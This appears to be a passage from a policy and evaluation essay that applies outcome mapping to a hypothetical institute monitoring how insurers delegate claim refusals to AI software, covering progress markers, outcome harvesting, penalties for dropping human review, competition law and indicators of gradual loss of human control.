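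| Claims managers slip test files with wrong recommendations into handlers' queues | Keep the wording, write new files | The new model may make subtler mistakes than the old one |
| Claims managers base caseloads on the time it takes to read a file | Rewrite if the work changes | Handlers may now have to check an agent's phone calls and letters as well |
| Heads of claims publish how many refusals went out before a handler had opened the file | Rewrite if agents can open files | The log may no longer show whether a person looked at anything |

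Markers that describe what people are allowed to do and what they must be able to reverse are the most likely to stay useful. Markers that depend on a particular screen, log or step in the work will become outdated sooner.

Scores are useful only when compared over time, and rewriting a marker breaks that comparison. The institute should keep a few markers fixed for the whole grant. When it changes any other marker, it should score both the old and new versions for one period. Otherwise, a jump from 20% to 60% might only mean that the new wording was easier to meet.

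Earl and colleagues suggest that when partners do not change, the team should ask whether the markers or its strategies are at fault. That is sensible, but it tempts a team to drop whatever it is failing to achieve. The institute should write down the reason for each change it makes, and ask the charity or the university group whether they find it convincing.

### When to start from the changes

Outcome harvesting starts from observed changes rather than planned ones. The World Bank tried it in about 20 of its knowledge projects.

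Polvi and Turner recommend it in their guidance note, which draws on their evaluation for the British High Commission in Tanzania. Britain had supported growth and investment there through diplomacy, technical advice and finance, and its officials could not predict which combination would work. The evaluation therefore combined an outcome harvest with a study of how the High Commission planned and coordinated its work.

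They describe seven steps. The team first decides what the harvest should cover and who will use it. It then lists its sources, including people who lost from the changes as well as those who gained, and collects evidence of change, asking about more than the programme. It writes each change as a short statement of who did what, when, where and why it matters. It tests the important statements in a second round, usually with new interviewees, and looks especially for evidence against the statements. Finally, it works out what contributed to each change and uses the findings.

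In Tanzania, the evaluators scored each kind of British support from 0 to 3 for its contribution to each of five outcomes, and challenged one another's scores. They later recommended a wider scale, because four scores left little room for nuance. They found that Britain had played a key role in building momentum for tax reform by combining research, advice from its own tax officials and pressure from diplomats. Tax collection improved over the decade, but they did not credit this to Britain alone.

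Polvi and Turner acknowledge that a harvest usually has no comparison group, so it can show that a contribution is plausible but cannot prove it. They suggest asking interviewees what would have happened without the programme. They also note that the analysis takes a lot of work and that the harvest depends on people being willing to talk.

Harvesting would be a better choice than progress markers where the institute has no partner and therefore no markers, as with the regulator or the smaller insurers. It would also be better if a new kind of AI agent changed claims work so much that the old markers no longer described it, or if a programme had started without recording where its partners stood.

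Journals are better than harvests for following partners that do not change. If an insurer has changed nothing in two years, the evaluator has no outcomes to harvest, but the journal still shows which markers the insurer has not met. A harvest can also miss people gradually losing authority to software if the evaluator asks only about achievements. The institute should ask each insurer, "Which decisions does the software make now that a person made last year?" These changes would also be outcomes, even though the institute did not want them.

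The institute keeps its journals throughout the grant and asks its outside evaluator to run a harvest in the final year. The evaluator should interview people before reading the journals, so that the institute's account does not shape the questions.

### How users have fared

Most of the evidence on how well outcome mapping works comes from people who chose to use it. For the method's tenth anniversary, Smith, Mauremootoo and Rassmann (2012) analysed where people had applied it, what they thought of it and what support they needed. Their study includes short accounts of projects and shows how practice had changed.

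Van Ongevalle and Peels collected feedback from 43 people who had used outcome mapping for the 2014 study in which users reported more trust among partners. These users found that the method helped them work with partners who had different expectations, learn from unpredictable effects, answer to several groups at once and adapt when circumstances changed. All of this would be useful for competitive delegation. But people who tried outcome mapping and gave up might have found it less helpful.

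In *Benefits and Challenges of Applying Outcome Mapping in an R4D project*, Sheriff and Schuetz (2010) describe a pilot of the method in Vietnam, in a project on community fish farming in seasonally flooded land. The project was part of a large multi-country programme that needed a way to record unexpected changes and "soft" results such as better governance. After the pilot, Sheriff and Schuetz proposed a shortened version for use with communities. The institute may need a shortened version too, because although its partners have more office staff than a fishing village, a head of claims is unlikely to spend three days in a design workshop.

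According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, case studies found that support from donors and senior managers had the most influence on whether project staff took up the method. The institute secured its funder's support before starting, but it is less protected if the funder's staff change and the new staff want a single number.

IDRC, which developed outcome mapping, now runs a large AI programme. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* describes a first phase in Africa worth 20 million Canadian dollars, and a second phase with the British government, in Africa, Asia and elsewhere, worth more than 100 million. The programme appears to rely on other evaluation tools, though it would be a natural place to use outcome mapping. In *AI4D Africa Mid-Term Evaluation* (2023), a call for bids to evaluate the first phase, IDRC asked for utilization-focused evaluation, which designs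 a study around the people who will use its findings. Michael Quinn Patton, who wrote the foreword to the outcome mapping manual, also wrote the standard book on utilization-focused evaluation.

For the second phase, *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), uses a table of indicators. The programme will judge its policy work by how many countries in Africa and Asia improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and its innovation work by how many projects expand, how many people they reach and how much extra money they raise. The review gave the programme an A+ for its outputs in the first year, when it was still setting baselines for its outcomes.

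The review also records behaviour that would fit well in an outcome journal. Researchers funded by the programme helped to draft national AI strategies in six countries, including Kenya, Ghana and Senegal, and governments consulted them more often as their reputation grew. The programme has less direct influence on an index score, which also changes much more slowly. The first edition of the index came out in 2024, and FCDO did not expect the next until mid-2026. A journal could have recorded within three months that a ministry had asked for a researcher's advice, and whether it had taken any.

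## When partners will not change or cannot change alone

Unlike a ministry that asks a researcher for advice, some of the hypothetical institute's insurers may not want to do anything. Suppose the largest of the twelve has let software issue refusals, which cut its claims costs by a third, and has promised its investors further cuts. Its head of claims will gladly send managers to a training day, but won't discuss caseloads, test files or handlers' power to overturn the software's decisions.

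Earl and colleagues' rule that a programme and its partner must agree on the progress markers makes little allowance for this situation. Later guidance from the Outcome Mapping Learning Community is less strict and describes partners' participation in writing markers as ideal. The original rule protects partners from outsiders who think they know best, but a large insurer has little need of protection from a grant-funded institute of eight people. Nobody has asked the claimants what they would agree to. If the institute followed the rule strictly, the insurer could veto every marker that would cost it money.

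### How practitioners have approached powerful partners

In October 2006 Ben Ramalingam asked the learning community how to get political leaders to accept that their own behaviour had to change, and ODI's digest summarises the replies. In eastern Indonesia, Petra Karetji's programme won the support of a few senior figures whom its boundary partners respected. These senior figures also served as the programme's advisory board, which eased some partners' suspicions. Nyangaga described a dairy project in Kenya that reached policymakers through local government departments and civil society groups that already supported the project.

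Enrique Mendizabal suggested that unless powerful people ask for outcome mapping, a team should "smuggle" it in and use it as its own guide. The team could talk about changing "the way we do things" instead of changing behaviour. He thought pilot projects were persuasive because they provide evidence of action rather than opinion. He also recommended peer pressure, observing that Peru's economic policy tends to copy Chile's.

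Jones and Hearn's 2009 review of case studies from six countries adds an example from a teacher-training programme in Zimbabwe, where openly questioning donors at monitoring meetings helped to balance an unequal relationship. These are mostly practitioners' own accounts, and none describes a company that profits from the practice a programme is meant to end.

Mendizabal and Ramalingam designed a tool in 2007 that does include opponents. In Mendizabal's guidance note, *The Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix (AIIM)*, a team places each actor on a grid. One axis shows how far the actor agrees with the team, and the other shows how much time and money it commits to the issue. The team should judge both from evidence of what the actor does. If participants cannot agree where an organisation belongs, they should split it into departments or individuals. At the large insurer, for example,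 the head of claims may oppose the institute while the company's lawyers, who would have to defend unread refusals in court, quietly agree with it.

When actors care about the issue but disagree with the team, *Analysing key policy actors with the alignment, interest and influence matrix (AIIM)* (Mendizabal, 2022) suggests trying to change their minds, neutralise their influence or change the terms of the debate. The original note also allows a team to only monitor an opponent that is too difficult to tackle for now.

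### What the institute can do about a refusal

The institute could start by looking for someone the head of claims listens to, perhaps one of the company's lawyers. A rival's head of claims might be better, if they can show that giving handlers more time led to fewer lawsuits.

The institute can also keep markers that the insurer has not agreed to. Nyangaga and Schaeffer recommend that early markers for partners "disinclined" to support a programme cover whether those partners learn what the programme wants and raise concerns, even if the programme can hope for no more than tolerance. The institute might record whether the head of claims answers its letters, or stops telling conferences that human review is obsolete. Mendizabal's advice about smuggling concerns how a team presents the method, and would not justify using a friendly visit to collect evidence against the host. The institute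 should tell all twelve insurers that it monitors the industry's public conduct, and should use only public evidence for markers they have not agreed to.

If persuasion fails, the institute can try to change the insurer's environment, as the strategy map allows. A regulator's rule or a professional standard could make it expensive to issue refusals that no one has read, whether or not the head of claims agrees. But the insurer would probably lobby against either one, with far more money than the institute has.

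Outcome mapping is a poor guide to open conflict. If the insurer keeps refusing valid claims, a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation may achieve more, and the charity that advises claimants is better placed to start one because it doesn't need the insurer's goodwill. The institute could then stop treating the insurer as a partner. It should still include that insurer when it reports its results, because dropping it would turn nine out of twelve into nine out of eleven without any insurer having changed.

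### How dependence on access can lead to capture

Economists call a regulator captured when it comes to serve the firms it oversees. Insurers could capture a small institute in a similar way without offering it money, because they control the logs, the interviews with handlers and the monthly visits from which the institute learns most of what it knows. Staff who fear losing this access may leave a criticism out of a report, and later drop a marker that an insurer finds awkward. Each concession can seem worth making to keep the relationship. Meanwhile, the insurer gains a respectable partner to mention when the regulator asks about its software.

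The public mark that the institute awards for sound refusals adds to the danger. If no large insurer holds it, the mark looks like a failure, so the institute has a reason to make the check easier.

Before the work starts, the institute should tell insurers in writing that it takes no money from them, that it will publish the names of any that refuse to take part, and that none of them can veto a report. It should also decide what would make it leave, perhaps a year in which an insurer meets only the markers that cost it nothing. Some insurers may reject these terms, and the institute would then know less about them. The outside evaluator can check for capture by listing every marker the institute dropped or softened and asking whether meeting each one would have cost the insurers money.

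### Two insurers that are willing but tied

Other insurers may agree with the institute and still not change. The table gives an invented example in which two insurers compete for the same customers. It shows what one insurer earns in a year, in millions of euros, depending on what it and its rival do. The same figures apply to both insurers.

| What the insurer does | Rival keeps human review | Rival drops human review |
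|---|---|---|
| Keeps human review | 10 | 5 |
| Drops human review | 13 | 7 |
| Drops human review and pays a penalty of 4 | 9 | 3 |

Without a penalty, the insurer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if the other keeps review, and 7 instead of 5 if the other drops it. So both drop review and earn 7, although both would have earned 10 by keeping it.

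One of these insurers would therefore have to accept a loss to meet a marker such as "Heads of claims keep human review of refusals". A head of claims might sincerely agree to it in a meeting and then fail to get the budget. That failure would not mean the institute should have run a better workshop.

With a penalty of 4 for dropping review, the insurer does better to keep review whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps review, the insurer earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If the rival drops review, those figures are 5 and 3. Any penalty above 3 has this effect. A penalty of 2.5 would be too small, because the insurer could still earn 10.5 by dropping review while its rival kept it. But if the rival had already dropped review, the insurer would do better to keep it, so one insurer would probably review refusals and the other would not. The penalty has to exceed 3 on average,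 so if the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine must be above 12.

*The AI Layoff Trap* reaches a similar conclusion about jobs. In its model, private bargaining, retraining and a universal basic income do not stop firms from automating too much, but a tax on automation does. This supports the case for a penalty on insurers only by analogy.

The example may be too pessimistic because it treats the decision as a one-time choice, whereas real insurers compete year after year. An insurer that drops review gains 3 in the first year, but if its rival then does the same, it earns 3 less in every later year than if both had kept review. Two patient insurers might therefore keep review without any penalty, as long as each can quickly see whether the other has kept it. This is a reason to publish figures on unread refusals. Twelve insurers are less likely to all keep review, because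 the others may not notice when a small one drops it, and they can punish it only by dropping review themselves. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's results may also drop review for the first-year gain.

### Markers for joint action

In this example, the institute still wants insurers to keep human review, but it should no longer expect one insurer to do so alone. Its markers therefore have to describe either joint action by insurers or action by a body that can impose a penalty.

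| Who acts | Progress marker | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Heads of claims publicly ask the regulator to penalise every insurer that sends out unread refusals | The regulator does nothing |
| Insurers | Heads of claims sign a commitment to review refusals that takes effect once insurers with 80% of policies have signed | Each insurer can still gain by breaking it |
| Insurers | Heads of claims let the same outside auditor check their refusals and publish the results | Customers may not care who fails |
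| Professional bodies | Officers give the regulator members' evidence of unread refusals and propose a penalty | Insurers lobby for a smaller one |
| Insurance regulator | Officials fine insurers for unread refusals by more than the insurers saved | Inspectors catch too few offenders |

The commitment with a threshold removes the fear of going first but not the temptation to leave later. Anthropic's withdrawn pledge shows that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when competitors press ahead. The commitment would be stronger if insurers that broke it had to pay the others or a fund for claimants.

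The last marker in the example matters most, but the regulator is not one of the institute's boundary partners. The institute should track what the regulator does without counting it as a partner's outcome, and judge its own work by the other four markers.

### Whether the method already covers this

A defender of outcome mapping could reply that the method never treated partners as isolated. Earl and colleagues include changes in relationships in their definition of an outcome. In their design workshop, the facilitator asks what new relationships a partner will have formed, and the strategy map includes networks in which partners support one another. The stewards of the Outcome Mapping Learning Community go further by presenting the method as a way to identify the parts of a system and the relationships between them. They expect demand for it to grow as the need for collective action grows.

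This reply is correct, but the method does not analyse incentives. Earl and colleagues list "incentives, rules, guidelines" among the things a programme can change in a partner's surroundings. They have the facilitator ask about obstacles, but not about what a partner would lose by changing first or how large an incentive would have to be. If the two insurers met every month, trusted each other more and shared their test results, the outcome journal would record real progress in their relationship, but either insurer could still earn an extra 3 million euros this year by dropping review.

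Shaxson and Clench (2011), in *Outcome mapping and social frameworks*, argue that outcome mapping can cover only one part of a chain of actors at a time because it deals with change between direct partners. They recommend adding a social framework, a tool devised by the evaluation consultant Rick Davies. With it, a team maps the whole network and distinguishes actors that are accountable for a result from those that only have a voice or provide a service. The team then works backwards from the people at the end of the chain, asking at each stage who else would have to act. In a British case with 17 actors, this led from consumers through suppliers and a distributor to the regulator and the policymaker.

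The institute's chain would start with a claimant who gets a refusal that somebody has properly considered. This requires a handler with enough time, which requires a head of claims who is able to provide it. That depends on the other insurers, and so on a regulator willing to penalise them. The institute would learn from the framework that it needs the regulator, but not that the penalty has to exceed 3. It should therefore write beside each marker what the partner would gain or lose if its rivals followed, and if they did not. Even rough estimates would show which markers require a partner to act against its own interests.

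### Competition law

Rivals who agree on how much time to spend on each claim may be breaking competition law, even if they mean well. An authority might be suspicious of the two insurers in the example because together they earn 20 million euros when both keep review and 14 million when both drop it, and some of the difference could come from customers who would otherwise pay lower premiums. An agreement has to be justified by what claimants gain, and insurers' profits are no evidence of that.

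AI developers already face this problem. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls it a ruse.

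The companies may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggests, through several routes that differ in protection and oversight. Lawyers have not settled the question, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing principles were enough.

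The hypothetical insurers would raise different legal questions, but the institute should still have a competition lawyer read the joint markers before inviting insurers to discuss them. A regulator's rule is usually safer than a private agreement because each insurer can comply without coordinating with its rivals.

### Telling unwillingness from inability

An insurer that wants to keep its savings has good reason to blame its competitors, so the institute needs a way to check that claim. The alignment and interest grid doesn't help much, because Hearn (2014), in *Alignment, Interest, Influence Matrix*, uses one part of the grid for all actors who share a programme's aim but are "unable or unwilling" to commit resources.

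Nyangaga and Schaeffer offer a better starting point, drawn from research on individual behaviour. A person changes only if they have the necessary skills, strongly intend to change, and face no constraint that makes the change impossible. An insurer without enough trained handlers lacks the skills, and one whose contract gives the supplier control over the software's settings faces a constraint. But the insurers in the example could meet all three conditions. They are able to keep human review but drop it because it costs them money.

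The institute can look for signs that distinguish a tied insurer from an unwilling one.

| What the institute checks | Sign of an unwilling insurer | Sign of a willing but tied insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Its view of a penalty that would apply to all twelve insurers | It opposes the penalty or asks for an exemption | It supports the penalty in public |
| Its conduct where customers cannot easily switch to a rival | It drops human review there too | It keeps human review there |
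| Its response to markers that cost almost nothing | It delays | It meets them |
| Its figures on what review costs and how much business it would lose | It refuses to share any | It shows them to the institute in confidence |
| What it tells investors about having fewer handlers | It presents the cuts as a success and promises more | It describes the same pressure that it describes to the institute |

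The first check is the most useful because a penalty would affect the two kinds of insurer differently. In the example, a penalty that made both firms keep review would let a tied insurer earn 10 instead of 7. An insurer that expects to win customers by delegating faster than anyone else would lose its advantage. But support for a rule can be self-serving, as critics of the AI companies' request for an exemption suspect. A large insurer might favour a rule with high fixed costs to drive out small rivals. The institute should ask whether the insurer would accept the same inspections and fines as everyone else, and who would find the rule hardest to follow.

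If an insurer is unwilling to change, the institute should record the refusal, end the monthly visits, and spend the time on the professional bodies and others who can change the conditions the insurer works under. If the insurer cannot change alone, the institute should stop asking it to and invite it to support a common rule. Meanwhile, the institute can ask for small steps, such as keeping a register. If the insurer lacks trained handlers, the institute can help plan their recruitment. If a contract is the obstacle, it can help prepare better terms for the next one.

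Many insurers will be partly unable to change alone and partly unwilling to change, and their managers may not know which matters more. A large enough penalty, if the regulator enforced it, would help to distinguish the two, because an insurer that still sent out refusals no one had read could no longer blame its rivals.

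## When every partner changes and the risk still grows

Suppose the hypothetical institute meets none of these obstacles. All twelve insurers are willing and able to change, and a claims handler now reads every contested claim, meaning every claim the software recommends refusing. Across the country, a contested claim can still become less likely to reach a person, because customers can buy their insurance from other insurers.

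### A perfect score in a worsening market

In this invented example, the twelve insurers review all their contested claims and the country's other insurers review one in ten.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve insurers' share of contested claims | 60% | 40% |
| Share of those that a person reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Share of other insurers' claims that a person reviews | 10% | 10% |
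| Share reviewed across the market | 60 + 4 = 64% | 40 + 6 = 46% |

No insurer has become less careful. The national figure falls by 18 points because a fifth of all contested claims has moved to insurers that seldom review them. Those insurers would have had to review 40% of their contested claims instead of 10% to keep the figure at 64%, and the institute has no markers for them.

The outcome journal would show every marker met in both years. The markers track what an insurer does, so they leave out its market share, which depends on customers, investors and rivals. In the institute's first table, those groups fill the only row with no single decision-maker.

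Something similar happened in American manufacturing between 1967 and 2012. *Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) summarises research which found that the typical firm's labour share (the part of its income that goes to workers) rose by 3 percentage points, while the sector's fell by 20 points, entirely because output moved towards firms with low labour shares. Today's AI had no part in this, but an evaluator who visited only typical firms over that period would have reported a slight improvement.

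Kulveit and colleagues predict that those who resist the pressure to replace people will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". The example shows how this could happen without any bankruptcies. But it assumes the prediction is right, so it isn't evidence for it. The twelve might be losing customers because of poor websites or high commissions. If human review accounts for €4 of a €60 difference in premiums, it probably isn't the main reason customers are leaving.

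In one version of the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but the firms are identical and all automate equally, so the gains cancel out. In the invented market, twelve insurers have agreed to hold back, so the others can gain share by automating. The institute's success could therefore be part of what makes automation profitable for them.

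The institute's work with the twelve still helped. If the twelve had behaved like the other insurers, people would review only 10% of contested claims. But the benefit is shrinking. If the twelve lose another third of their share over the next three years, the national figure will fall to 34%.

### Remedies that shift the burden

A remedy can also improve the outcomes a programme monitors while causing harm elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Suppose AI replaces so many workers that the government taxes AI profits and pays people an income. That solves the immediate problem. But a government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, which gives it a reason to listen to them. If it distributes wealth from AI instead, it needs them less and they need it more, so economic influence shifts from citizens to the state.

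Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is imperfect, since Norway has had oil revenue for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that legislators should tax AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But such a tax could itself create the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues, so how the government spends the money matters. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes using its automation tax to fund retraining. If that worked, people would earn wages again and the tax could shrink, whereas permanent benefits would leave them dependent on the state.

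The institute could easily miss a shifted burden. Suppose employers across the invented country replace staff with software, and the number of people living on payments from the four agencies rises from 200,000 to 600,000. The agencies meet all their markers, and every claimant can still have an official reverse a decision. But if a later government let software refuse benefits, three times as many people would be exposed. The institute has separate sets of markers for insurers and agencies, and neither covers people who move from wages to benefits.

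The system map that practitioners now draw before choosing partners could help. In the 2021 review by the Outcome Mapping Learning Community, Terry Smutylo says the method prompts a team to ask "who has to have support from what?" The institute could draw an arrow for each kind of dependence, such as wages, taxes and benefits, and ask how each dependence would change if every partner met its markers. It would need to redraw the map during the grant, because the dependence may not exist at the start.

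### When the partner on the map no longer decides

The same review states that "all change is about human behaviour". This premise lets a team turn a large problem into a list of people, but it becomes weaker when AI agents make the decisions.

Suppose one of the twelve insurers installs an agent that sorts incoming claims, sets handlers' caseloads every night and chooses which evidence they see first. The institute's map still names the head of claims as the person who decides caseloads. After a good meeting with the institute, the head of claims lowers caseloads. A week later the agent raises them again, because the finance director has told it to keep the backlog below 2,000 files.

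The institute would do better to mark the agent on its map than to add it to its list of boundary partners. A boundary partner is supposed to agree to the changes and take them over when the programme leaves, but the developer could replace this agent with a new version next month. The institute should also find out who writes the agent's instructions, who can change its settings and who can stop it. In this case, those questions lead to the finance director, whom the institute has never met.

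A defender of the premise could reply that people still choose to delegate. Jedlička borrows Alex Roland's image, from *War and Technology* (2016), of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. People make choices both when they invent something and when they adopt it. On this view, the agent's conduct follows from decisions by the finance director and the developer, so human behaviour still explains the change. The reply is a useful warning against treating AI as a force of nature, and it holds wherever somebody approved the delegation and could withdraw it.

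It stops working when nobody can withdraw the delegation any more. *Behavioural feasible set* points out that economic theories of delegation assume an organisation can revise the limits it has set. An insurer may lose that ability because it has no trained claims handlers left, or because its rivals would put it out of business first. The loss can also be less visible. If the head of claims renews the agent's authority every year based on a report the agent wrote, a person still formally chooses, but the agent has framed the choice.

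The institute could test this with a drill. Once a year, each insurer would pick one type of claim at random, switch off the software for a week and have handlers decide those claims themselves. If the handlers can do it, people can still take back decisions on that type of claim, at least briefly. If an insurer says the drill is too risky, the institute should stop recording its head of claims as the person who decides. A week's drill can't show whether an insurer could stay competitive if it worked this way for a year.

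The reply has a further weakness when applied to society as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals, and notes that humanity has no defined centre of authority. Every head of claims could truthfully say that they chose to delegate, even though nobody chose how much was delegated overall.

A society can also recover from things that would ruin a single firm, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. An insurer without trained handlers can recruit them from another insurer. Once no insurer has any and no professional body trains them, the industry can't recover this way, even though people chose each step that led there.

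### Who should answer for the impact

Suppose the institute's funder has to decide whether to renew the grant. Every partner has met every marker, but the share of contested claims that a person reviews has fallen from 64% to 46%.

Earl and colleagues want donors to hold a programme accountable for showing that it is progressing towards impact and becoming more effective, but not for the impact itself. The institute seems to have done well by that standard.

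Guidance used in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gives the opposite advice. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Nailing the basics* explains how to write a theory of change, which sets out the steps from a charity's activities to its effect on the world. The first common mistake it lists is "not making fundamental impact the goal". Its example is an Indian programme that pays people to have children immunised. A charity that aims only to increase immunisations may choose a district with good clinics, where it can immunise the most children, whereas one that aims to save lives may choose a district with more disease. The institute could make the same mistake by working with the insurers that are easiest to persuade while contested claims move elsewhere.

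Charity Entrepreneurship is also worried about feedback. A business with a bad idea soon runs out of customers, but an ineffective charity can carry on for years.

The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens both positions. It supports Earl and colleagues because nobody can observe whether humanity has permanently lost its influence until it is too late to help, so a funder that waited for proof of impact could not act on it. Funders can observe insurers' conduct now, while it can still change. It would also be unfair to blame eight people for an entire market, and few would take on such a risk if funders blamed them for it.

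Charity Entrepreneurship's argument is stronger when a harm is irreversible, because there is no second attempt. In ordinary development work, a team that reasons badly about how behaviour leads to impact may waste a grant, but the next team can learn from it. If the institute is wrong about how insurers' conduct protects people's authority, it could keep getting good scores until nobody can correct the mistake. It therefore has more reason than most programmes to check its reasoning against what happens in the world, even with imperfect data.

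The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Charity Entrepreneurship wants every step of a theory of change to name who acts, as in "parents bring children to immunization camps" rather than "children are brought". Earl and colleagues want a programme to show that it is progressing towards impact, which is hard to do without checking the current situation.

They still disagree about what a funder should reward. It is probably fairest to hold the institute accountable for noticing that the national figure is falling, finding out why and changing its plan. The funder shouldn't punish it for the fall itself, but may still decide that the next grant would do more good elsewhere, even if the markers are perfect.

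### Indicators of the state of the world

Evaluators have already combined the two levels. In *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research* (2020), Belcher, Davel and Claus object that outcome mapping avoids higher-level impacts and doesn't account for what would have happened without the programme. Their method still focuses on changes by particular actors, but evaluators work back from the long-term goal, write down each link as a hypothesis and test rival explanations. They designed it for research projects and used it in five evaluations. It doesn't provide a true comparison group either, and an evaluation at the end of a grant would come too late for the institute to change course.

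The institute can get much of the benefit during the grant by tracking a few indicators of the state of the world alongside its progress markers.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contested claims that a person reviews, across all insurers | Customers are moving to insurers that skip review | Some insurers won't share data, and a review may be nominal |
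| Share of wrong refusals that people can reverse in time | Software refuses claims faster than people can correct them | A €50 claim counts as much as a disability pension |
| Share of households that live mainly on state payments | A remedy has shifted the burden to the state | It also rises as the population ages |
| Labour's share of national income | People are losing economic weight | It has many causes besides AI |

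Kulveit and colleagues propose labour's share of income as one of their metrics, and it is already available for many countries. In the United States, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If this continues, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

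That fits the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment but is weak evidence for it, because the decline began long before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) presents a series for nonfarm businesses that fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The level depends on the definition, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* shows. Kulveit and colleagues used another series, which had stayed near 60% for over a century. A team should therefore choose one series at the start and keep to it.

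Labour's share can fall without workers earning less, because profits may be growing faster. It would also hold steady if every handler kept their job but approved whatever the software recommended, even though people would have lost control of claims. Twelve insurers are too few to move any national figure noticeably, so the institute can use the share as a sign of the wider trend, but not as a measure of its own work.

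The share of decisions that people can reverse is much closer to the institute's purpose, but nobody publishes it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests related measures for software operations, such as how many actions AI tools start and how often people override them. It also predicts that the risk of irreversible harm will grow faster than error rates suggest once systems take more actions and become more closely connected. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this, but arithmetic shows why volume matters. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1% of claims, and staff can reopen 300 cases a month. With 10,000 claims a month, they can correct all 100 errors. With 100,000 claims, there are 1,000 errors and they can correct only 30%, although the software is just as accurate and the staff have the same powers.

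The charity that advises claimants could estimate the figure by picking wrongly refused claims at random from its files, including those from insurers outside the programme, and recording how many of them a person corrected within a month. Its clients aren't typical, because many claimants never ask for help. The charity would also need to check that a person reopened each case, since an insurer could let software handle the appeals too. People may also keep the power to reverse decisions long after they have lost the knowledge needed to tell which ones are wrong.

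### A rule for revising the map

Indicators won't help if the institute can always explain them away, for example by dismissing a small fall as noise or blaming a large one on somebody else. The institute should decide in advance what would make it reconsider. Charity Entrepreneurship gives an example of a stricter rule, in which an organisation commits to closing if its evaluation doesn't reach a set level of cost-effectiveness.

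The institute might adopt a rule that if its partners hold or improve their scores over two half-yearly reviews while the national share of reviewed claims falls by five percentage points or more, it has three months to revise its map or explain to its funder in writing why it won't. Someone from outside, such as a member of the university group, should take part. The five-point threshold is a judgement, since a lower one would produce false alarms and a higher one would waste time.

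The institute first checks that nobody has changed how insurers count reviews. It then separates the effects of insurers' conduct and market share. If the twelve had started to review fewer claims, the institute would need a better strategy for them. In the example, all 18 points come from market share, so more visits to the twelve won't help. The map leaves out whoever influences where customers go. That might be price comparison websites, which could show how often each insurer has a person review refusals, or employers that buy cover for their staff. To add one of these, the institute would have to cut back elsewhere, perhaps on its work with the twelve.

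If the institute can't reach anyone who matters, it should tell the funder and suggest who could, perhaps an organisation that works directly with the regulator. The rule should also apply in reverse. If the national figure rises while the partners' scores don't change, something else is protecting claimants, and the institute should find out what before claiming credit.

Where a loss would be hard to reverse, the institute has to act before the indicator reaches the danger point. Suppose the country would need 1,000 people who can assess a claim unaided in order to take contested claims back from software. The number of such people is falling by 200 a year, and training a new assessor takes three years. If the professional bodies wait until 1,000 remain, only 400 will be left when the first new trainees qualify. The bodies need to start training people while there are still 1,600.
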